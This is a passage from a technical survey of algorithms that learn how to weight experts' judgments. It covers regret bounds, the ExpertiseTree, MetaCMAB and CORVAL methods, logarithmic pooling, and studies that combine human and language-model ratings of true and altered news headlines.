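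Dividing the cases leaves each copy with fewer rounds to learn from. If regret grows like $\sqrt T$ and a fraction $p$ of the cases goes to one side, the total regret of two copies is $\sqrt p + \sqrt{1-p}$ times that of one. For an even split that is $\sqrt 2$, or 41% more. If a single copy has a regret of 105 over 1,000 headlines, an even split is worthwhile only if separate weights improve the average result by more than 0.043 per headline. Over 10,000 headlines, the threshold falls to 0.014. With a separate copy for each of 64 equally common kinds of case, total regret is eight times that of a single copy, and 1,000 headlines leave only about 16 for each kind.

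Settling on one expert can be much worse than combining them. If each of four checkers is best on a different quarter of the headlines, an aggregator that settles on one of them uses the wrong checker for the other three quarters, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

The simulations used 4 or 32 experts, 1,000 rounds, and cases that fell into 1, 4, 16 or 64 regions. In each region, each expert was randomly made either honest or deliberately misleading. Only two of the recorded features determined the region. With more than one region, MetaCMAB failed to learn, unsurprisingly, since an expert's good and bad regions roughly cancel out. With one region, ExpertiseTree did almost as well as MetaCMAB. As the number of regions grew, ExpertiseTree fell further behind a version that knew the regions in advance, but it did better than methods that learned only from the most similar 1% or 10%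 of past cases. Irrelevant features hurt the incremental version more, because chance patterns led it to make divisions it couldn't undo.

Real checkers don't switch from honest to hostile when the topic changes, so separate weights for each topic should help less with people. A website would need more headlines before separate weights did better than a single set.

### CORVAL: combining experts whose skill drifts

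All these methods assume that an expert's skill on a given kind of case stays the same. One way to drop this assumption is to discard old results. REXP4, the algorithm in *Dynamic Ensemble Active Learning* (2018), does this by restarting EXP4 from time to time. Its regret is measured against the best expert at each step, but the goal is still to find one expert rather than combine several.

Abels, Trianni and colleagues introduced *CORVAL* in *Collective Intelligence in Decision-Making with Non-Stationary Experts* (July 2025). CORVAL learns a combination of experts and adapts it as they change, as when people keep learning or AI models receive updates. It did better than the best single expert and earlier methods in tests on several changing problems, including active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a person should label next.

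Any such method must set how fast it forgets old results. Forgetting too fast makes its estimates of the experts' accuracies noisy, and forgetting too slowly leaves them out of date. Bonald and Combes analyse this tradeoff for the version of their weighted vote that handles changing skill by counting recent rounds more than old ones. At the best setting, the error in the estimated accuracies grows as the cube root of the speed of change, ignoring logarithmic factors, so drift that is eight times slower roughly halves the error. In a simulation with ten labellers, each one's error rate went from 0 to 50% and back about every 630 tasks. The algorithm followed these changes well when it halved the weight of a result after about 23 tasks.

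Under full feedback, fixed share has a regret guarantee that requires no assumptions about the experts. If the website runs it on the 65,535 committees that can be formed from 16 checkers, its regret against the best sequence of committees with three switches is at most 180 over 1,000 headlines. For sequences of single checkers, the limit is 126.

### Learning a committee or a weighted vote

*Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, NeurIPS 2025) presents two algorithms for learning whose votes to count. After each round, the aggregator finds out which experts were right. The two algorithms are measured against different benchmarks.

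*Successive expert elimination* looks for the best committee in which everyone has one vote. If mistakes are independent, that committee consists of the $k$ most accurate experts for some $k$, so there is no need to search through all committees. The algorithm lets everyone vote at first. Once it has established with high confidence that some experts are less accurate than another, it calculates whether their votes could still help the committee, and drops them if not. With $N$ experts and $T$ rounds, its regret is at most of order $N\ln T/g^2$, where $g$ is the smallest gap in accuracy between any two experts. For 20 experts, 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.01, this is about 1.8 million, far more than the number of rounds, so the bound is uninformative. In a simulation with those 20 experts, the algorithm's total regret was 546 over roughly 10,000 rounds. The best committee had nine members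 and an accuracy of 99.2%, and the algorithm reached 98.0%.

The other algorithm learns a weighted vote. It adds an allowance for uncertainty to each expert's estimated accuracy, then calculates the best weights for those optimistic figures. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{NT\ln T}$, or about 910 for nine experts and 10,000 rounds. With nine language models answering school mathematics questions, its total regret was 587, and its vote reached 92.7% accuracy, the best possible for the panel. The calculation covers every combination of right and wrong answers, which is 512 for nine experts and about a million for 20.

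Liu and Etesami state that their guarantees hold even when experts make correlated mistakes, but they define regret with the formula for independent experts, which uses only individual accuracies. If Cleo copies Ben, the formula still gives the majority vote an accuracy of 74.1%, although its real accuracy is 65%. A website that uses this vote has no regret by their definition, even though it would do better by following Ana, who is right 70% of the time.

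### Averaging log odds

There are several ways to average experts' probabilities. If Ana says 0.1% and Ben says 50%, the ordinary average is about 25%. *Logarithmic pooling* averages their log odds instead, which gives about 3%. This makes sense if Ana's forecasts are reliable, since her 0.1% then means she has strong evidence, while Ben's 50% means he has none.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) shows how to learn the weights for such an average under the logarithmic loss, measuring regret against the best fixed weights in hindsight. For ordinary averages of probabilities, Volodimir Vovk and Chris Watkins had shown in 1998 that regret against the best weights can be held to logarithmic growth in $T$.

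For logarithmic pooling, no aggregator can keep regret low against an unrestricted adversary. Suppose a game has $T$ headlines and Ana has at least half the weight in the first round. The adversary has her give a probability of $e^{-T}$ to the outcome that happens, while Ben says 50%. The pooled forecast for that outcome is close to zero, so the website loses at least about $T/2$, or 500 in a game of 1,000 headlines, while Ben loses 0.69. If Ben is perfect from then on, the website can never make up the difference.

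Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that the experts are *calibrated*, which means that of all the events an expert calls 10% likely, 10% happen. The adversary can still choose how the experts' forecasts are related. The algorithm sets its weights before it sees the forecasts. After each outcome, it calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the loss and moves the weights in the direction that would have reduced it. Its expected regret is of order $\sqrt T\ln T$. Doubling the number of experts multiplies the regret bound by at least 2.4, whereas going from 16 to 32 experts multiplies Hedge's bound by 1.1.

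The result holds even without perfect calibration, as long as no expert ever understates the probability of an outcome by more than some constant factor. Trained neural networks often come close to this, which is one reason Neyman and Roughgarden give for the assumption. People often don't, as the football contest showed, and a single forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens violates the condition for any constant.

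## Tests on recorded human judgments, 2024 and 2025

MetaCMAB and ExpertiseTree had done well mostly on simulated experts, whose errors followed simple formulas. In a preregistered study, Abels and colleagues collected headline ratings from 200 participants and replayed them through several algorithms to test whether the two methods also work with people.

### The headline experiment

The researchers recruited the participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and paid them a flat rate of £6 an hour. They left out another 26 people who didn't finish. The median participant took just under nine minutes to rate 48 headlines, or about 11 seconds per headline.

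Every headline compared two groups of people by gender, ethnicity or age, and reported something clearly good for one group and bad for the other, so swapping the groups made it false. The experiment used the original and altered versions of 120 headlines but put them in different sets, so nobody saw both. There were five sets of 48 headlines, half of them altered, and 40 people rated each set, for a total of 9,600 ratings. The participants didn't know what share of the headlines was altered.

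For every even group size from 2 to 36, the researchers drew 1,000 groups from the 40 people who had rated the same set. They then replayed each group's ratings through five methods:

- following a member chosen at random
- a plain average of the ratings, which the paper calls a "weighted majority vote" because a "very likely" moves the average further than a "likely" (it doesn't learn, unlike Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithm)
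- EXP4, which moves weight towards the best single member
- MetaCMAB, which learns a weight for each member by regression
- ExpertiseTree, which can learn separate weights for gender, ethnicity and age.

### How the algorithms did

EXP4 did no better than the plain average, and both did worse than the best member of the group. MetaCMAB and ExpertiseTree initially matched the average and then improved. The table gives their results for groups of 36.

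| | Beat the best member | Beat the second-best member | Started to outperform the best member after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCMAB | 30% of cases | 40% of cases | 42 headlines |
| ExpertiseTree | 45% of cases | 56% of cases | 24 headlines |

The first two columns count the whole game, including the early headlines on which the algorithms were still learning. Over a whole game, ExpertiseTree usually didn't beat the best member, but in groups of eight or more it was ahead by the last headline. In large groups, it usually learned separate weights for all three topics. Separate weights helped surprisingly soon, given that each topic had only 16 headlines.

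The best member is a hard benchmark to match because, with only 48 headlines, the top score can depend heavily on luck. Suppose 36 checkers are equally skilled, and each has a 55% chance of judging any headline correctly. On average, the best of them will get about 70% of the 48 headlines right, roughly seven more than a typical member. An aggregator that follows one person at a time can't avoid a regret of about seven, since no checker is more skilled than the others. Only a method that combines several people's judgments can close the gap.

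The evidence for large groups is also weaker than you might expect from 1,000 groups per set. Any two groups of 36 drawn from the same 40 people share at least 32 members, so the results for this size come from five nearly fixed panels. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling the simulations, so they measure the precision of the average for these 200 people. A new panel could do better or worse by more than those intervals indicate.

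#### Confidence

If people's stated confidence matched their accuracy, a vote weighted by confidence would consistently beat the best member. The participants were right 60.6% of the time when they chose one of the "very" answers and 54.2% when they chose a weaker one. Their confidence was somewhat informative, but people who are very sure should be right far more often than 61% of the time.

Giving stronger opinions more weight still helped a great deal, raising the vote's accuracy from 54.8% to 64.0%. The plain average gives a "very likely" twice the weight of a "likely", because the two ratings are 0.5 and 0.25 away from "undecided". The log-odds rule for independent experts gives a ratio of about 2.6, so the five-point scale happened to come close to the right weights.

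### What happened to people's biases

Participants tended to believe headlines about age whether or not they were true, and to doubt headlines about ethnicity. To check whether this depended on the particular stories, the researchers swapped an age group into headlines about ethnicity or gender, and the other way round. The pattern depended on the group the headline mentioned.

Men were less accurate than women on headlines about gender, and people over 35 were less accurate than younger people on headlines about age. Ethnic background made no significant difference.

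These individual differences didn't help in putting together a panel. Women were more accurate individually, but the average of all their ratings was no better than the average of all the men's. This is probably because the women's answers were more alike, with an average correlation of 0.220 compared with 0.178 for men. Mixed groups had a correlation of 0.194 and did no better either.

A method that judges a pair of headlines well should accept the real version and reject the altered one. If it accepts both, it is responding to the subject or the wording. If it accepts only the altered one, its judgment probably reflects a stereotype. The table sorts the 120 pairs by these outcomes.

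| | Plain average | EXP4 | ExpertiseTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions judged correctly | 52 | 49 | 97 |
| Both accepted | 34 | 41 | 11 |
| Both rejected | 15 | 14 | 8 |
| Both judged wrongly | 19 | 16 | 4 |

Counted this way, the plain average and EXP4 each get 153 of the 240 headlines right, or 64%. MetaCMAB reduced the number of pairs judged wrongly from 19 to 8 but increased the number rejected from 15 to 25. In the table, ExpertiseTree is correct 89% of the time. That is much better than its round-by-round results, where it only gradually caught up with the best member, so a website with a single panel would probably get worse results than the table shows.

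The researchers also modelled each method's average distance loss for each kind of headline. Someone who always answered "undecided" would have a loss of 0.5.

| | Plain average | EXP4 | MetaCMAB | ExpertiseTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, altered | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Age, real | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Ethnicity, altered | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Ethnicity, real | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
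| Gender, altered | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Gender, real | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The plain average did worse than an answer of "undecided" on altered headlines about age, because the panel members tended to believe them. MetaCMAB reduced this bias, and with ExpertiseTree no difference between kinds of headline was statistically significant.

EXP4 had no significant differences either, but this is weak evidence that it was unbiased. Its estimates were two to three times as uncertain as the average's, so even a large difference could have gone undetected. Its errors look slightly lower than the average's, although the two methods gave the same number of correct verdicts. Under the distance loss, the error of an average rating is no lower than the members' average error, so averaging helps only when the website turns the result into a verdict. For example, ratings of 0.75, 0.75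 and 0.25 for a real headline have an average error of 0.42. Their mean, 0.58, has the same error but gives the right verdict.

### What the theory promised for 48 headlines

The poor result for EXP4 doesn't contradict its guarantee, because for a game this short the guarantee is empty. Suppose the algorithm has two actions, calling a headline real or altered, and a rating of 0.75 means a 75% probability of calling it real. With 36 experts and 48 rounds, the bound is

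$$\sqrt{2TK\ln N} = \sqrt{2\cdot 48\cdot 2\cdot \ln 36} \approx 26.$$

Tossing a coin for each of the 48 verdicts would give 24 wrong on average. EXP4's guarantee would allow more mistakes than that even if one member had been perfect. With a best member who is right 65% of the time, it allows 43. Shrinking the panel doesn't solve the problem, since even with two members the guarantee allows 11.5 more mistakes than the best member makes.

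The paper's formal listing describes a slightly different game. In each round the algorithm gets a set of headlines, chooses one, and learns only whether that one is real. Abels and colleagues don't state the size of a set. If it is $k$, there are $k$ actions and $48/k$ rounds. The bound depends only on the product of these two numbers, so it is 18.5 for every $k$. With two headlines per set, the bound is 18.5 over 24 rounds, while choosing at random would fail in 12.

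A website that checks one headline at a time and learns whether each is true has full feedback, so it could use Hedge instead. Hedge's regret bound for the same panel is 9.3 mistakes. If the best member in hindsight is right 70% of the time, the website makes at most 23.7 mistakes on average, a limit only slightly below the average from guessing.

The next table shows how many headlines a panel of 36 needs before the guarantee beats a coin toss, depending on how good its best member is.

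| Best member is right | EXP4 | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 5,700 | 720 |
| 60% | 1,430 | 180 |
| 65% | 640 | 80 |
| 70% | 360 | 45 |

Collecting this many ratings is feasible. At 11 seconds per headline, rating 720 headlines takes a little over two hours, and paying 36 people to do it at Prolific rates would cost about £480. Rating 5,700 headlines would take each person about 18 hours and cost about £3,800 in total. But beating a coin toss is a low standard. To guarantee an average regret of 0.01, each person would have to rate about 18,000 headlines with Hedge, which would take 56 hours, or about 143,000 with EXP4, which would take eleven 40-hour weeks. No one would stay equally skilled for that long.

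The bounds also rank the methods in the wrong order for this experiment. MetaCMAB did clearly better than EXP4, but the learning term in its bound, ignoring constants, is $\sqrt{NT\ln K}$, which is about 35 for this panel, compared with 18.5 for EXP4.

EXP4's learning rate may have made things worse. At the recommended rate for this game, 0.27, a member who is right 70% of the time would end with only about 17% of the weight if the other 35 were right 55% of the time. In the experiment, EXP4 tended to put most of its weight on one member, which suggests a higher rate. After a few dozen headlines, that member might just have been lucky.

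### Crowds of people and language models

In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) gave the same headlines to 18 language models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and combined their ratings with those of the original participants. Each prompt included four example headlines with answers. The average participant was right 55% of the time, the average model 61%, and the best model, GPT-4o, 72%.

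The table gives the accuracy of groups of eight models under three ways of combining their ratings. "Selected" means the researchers picked the models with the highest scores on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, instead of picking at random.

| Group of eight | Plain average | One weight per member | Separate weights per topic (ExpertiseTree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
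| Models | 65.2% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| People and models | 64.1% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| Selected models | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and selected models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

Even a plain average of eight selected models did worse than GPT-4o alone. Learned weights helped every kind of group, and the last group in the table beat GPT-4o by about nine percentage points.

With ExpertiseTree, a group of people did better than a group of randomly chosen models, although the models were more accurate individually. The models tended to make the same mistakes. Abels and Lenaerts measure this with the *Q-statistic*. For two raters, let $a$ be the number of headlines that both get right, $b$ the number that both get wrong, and $c$ and $d$ the numbers that only one or only the other gets right. Then

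$$Q = \frac{ab - cd}{ab + cd}.$$

The value is 0 when raters' mistakes are independent and near 1 when their mistakes mostly coincide. If two people are both right about 16 headlines, both wrong about 12, and each is right about 10 that the other gets wrong, the value is 0.32. If they are both right about 21, both wrong about 15, and each is right about 6 that the other gets wrong, it is 0.79. The average was 0.39 for pairs of people, 0.86 for pairs of models and 0.55 in mixed groups.

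This also explains why adding models didn't help much. The plain average of randomly chosen models stopped improving at about four models, while groups of people kept improving up to 16, the largest size tested. Larger groups of selected models did worse, because each added model was weaker than those already included and made much the same mistakes.

The models and the participants both gave higher ratings to real headlines about good outcomes for white people than to those about good outcomes for African Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.17 for people and 0.24 for the average of the models. ExpertiseTree reduced the gap to 0.14 when it combined the models, 0.08 when it combined people, and 0.04 when it combined people with selected models. An aggregator can correct a bias only if some members of the group don't share it.

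Abels and Lenaerts used *cross-validation*, which fits the weights on some headlines and tests them on others, instead of learning the weights online. An online aggregator starts with no data, and its early mistakes count, so the table is closer to what a website could reach after a training period than to its average over the whole game. Exam scores exist before the first headline arrives, so a website could use them to set the starting weights in an online system.

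The study used one dataset and models from 2023 and 2024. Abels and Lenaerts note that newer versions may behave differently. If models become much more accurate on such headlines, people would be worth including only if they were right where the models are wrong.

### Learning whom to ask

In the studies so far, one central algorithm sets the weights. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2025) instead simulates a community whose members each learn whom to consult. The simulation uses the recorded answers of 376 Americans from an earlier study of ways to combine probabilities. They had stated the probability that each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was true. Half of the claims were true.

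Each simulated person, or *agent*, gives the answers of one participant and has an urn that starts with one ball for every agent, including themselves. In every round, an agent does the following:

1. The agent picks one of the 1,200 claims at random and draws a ball, which names the person to consult.
2. The truth comes out, and the agent compares the squared losses of the two answers.
3. If the other person's answer was better, the agent adds a ball with that person's name. Otherwise the agent adds a ball with their own name.

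An agent who follows this rule never calculates anyone's track record. The rule is also much gentler than Hedge, because one success raises a person's chance of being drawn from 1 in 376 to 2 in 377 and no one ever loses a ball.

Even so, the agents came to consult the better-informed people more often. In a typical run of 1,000 rounds, the correlation between how often others consulted a person and how many claims that person judged correctly rose to about 0.81. The correlation with the person's squared loss, where lower is better, reached about −0.53. In a second version, everyone drew from a common urn that pooled all the balls, which works like a shared reputation and identified the best people faster.

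The correlation is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The agents made 376,000 comparisons in total, and they learned from the same claims that defined who was good. The headline experiment, by contrast, had 48 headlines, and its algorithms had to judge each one before learning the answer.

Douven and Kriegeskorte also report that agents did better than they would have by relying on themselves, but the way they measure this guarantees the result. They record the lower of the agent's own loss and the consulted agent's loss, chosen after the truth is known. Suppose Ana gives a true claim a probability of 0.6 and consults Ben. If Ben says 0.9, her recorded loss is his 0.01. If he says 0.2, it is her own 0.16 instead of his 0.64. Consulting someone at random could never look harmful by this measure. In reality, Ana has to decide whether to trust Ben before she learns who was right.

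The reported benefit was largest at the start and then shrank. Douven and Kriegeskorte attribute this to lucky answers, which leave balls in the urn for people who aren't better informed, and suggest letting agents remove such people after repeated failures. Another feature of the rule would also shrink the benefit. Agents who draw their own ball get no measured benefit from that round, but they always add another of their own balls because an answer can't beat itself. An agent who does at least as well as the person consulted half of the time would have their own name on nearly half of the balls after 1,000 rounds.

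### Nobody in these tests could react

All these studies replayed answers that people had given earlier, so the ratings are the same whichever algorithm uses them. This makes comparisons between algorithms clean and makes regret equal to policy regret.

Testing on recorded judgments also removes most of what makes people difficult as experts. The participants in the headline experiment never found out which headlines were real, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes. They didn't know that an algorithm would weight their answers, so they couldn't lose interest because of a low weight or exaggerate to get a higher one. They received the same pay whatever they said, and they worked alone. Hardly anyone's skill would have drifted in nine minutes. Most were probably not trained fact-checkers, though Abels and colleagues point out that websites that crowdsource fact-checking would attract similar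 people.

An earlier project by the same group came a little closer to a live test. In *Bias Mitigation in Decision-Making with Expert Advice*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) planned a 15-minute online quiz about headlines, loan applications and the risk of reoffending. Afterwards, each participant would get a report on their biases and on how strongly their advice had influenced a central aggregator, so the report couldn't change the answers the aggregator used.

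In other experiments people did learn, but no algorithm weighted their advice. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* describes two by Almaatouq and colleagues, with 719 and 702 participants in groups of 12. Over 20 rounds, people estimated the correlation between the points in a scatter plot. In one condition, they learned the right answer after every round, saw how accurate others had been, and could choose up to three people whose answers they would see in the next round. They could therefore get better at the task and change whom they trusted, as a panel of checkers would. But 20 rounds are too few for any of the guarantees above to matter.

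*The Delusional Hedge Algorithm as a Model of Human Learning from Diverse Opinions* (2024) reports an experiment in which people acted as the aggregator, using the opinions of several sources to make yes-or-no predictions over 100 rounds. A modified version of Hedge fitted their choices better than the standard one, most clearly when nobody told them the right answers. Standard Hedge learns nothing without those answers because it has no losses to update on, but the participants still changed how much they trusted each source. A checker on a real panel may well do the same with colleagues' ratings, and start to copy those who seem reliable long before the truth about any headline comes out.

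No published experiment appears to have people give advice repeatedly and learn from the outcomes while an algorithm such as Hedge or EXP4 adjusts their influence. The results for ExpertiseTree and MetaCMAB are therefore evidence about combining fixed human judgments. It remains untested whether the same weights would work on people who know about them.
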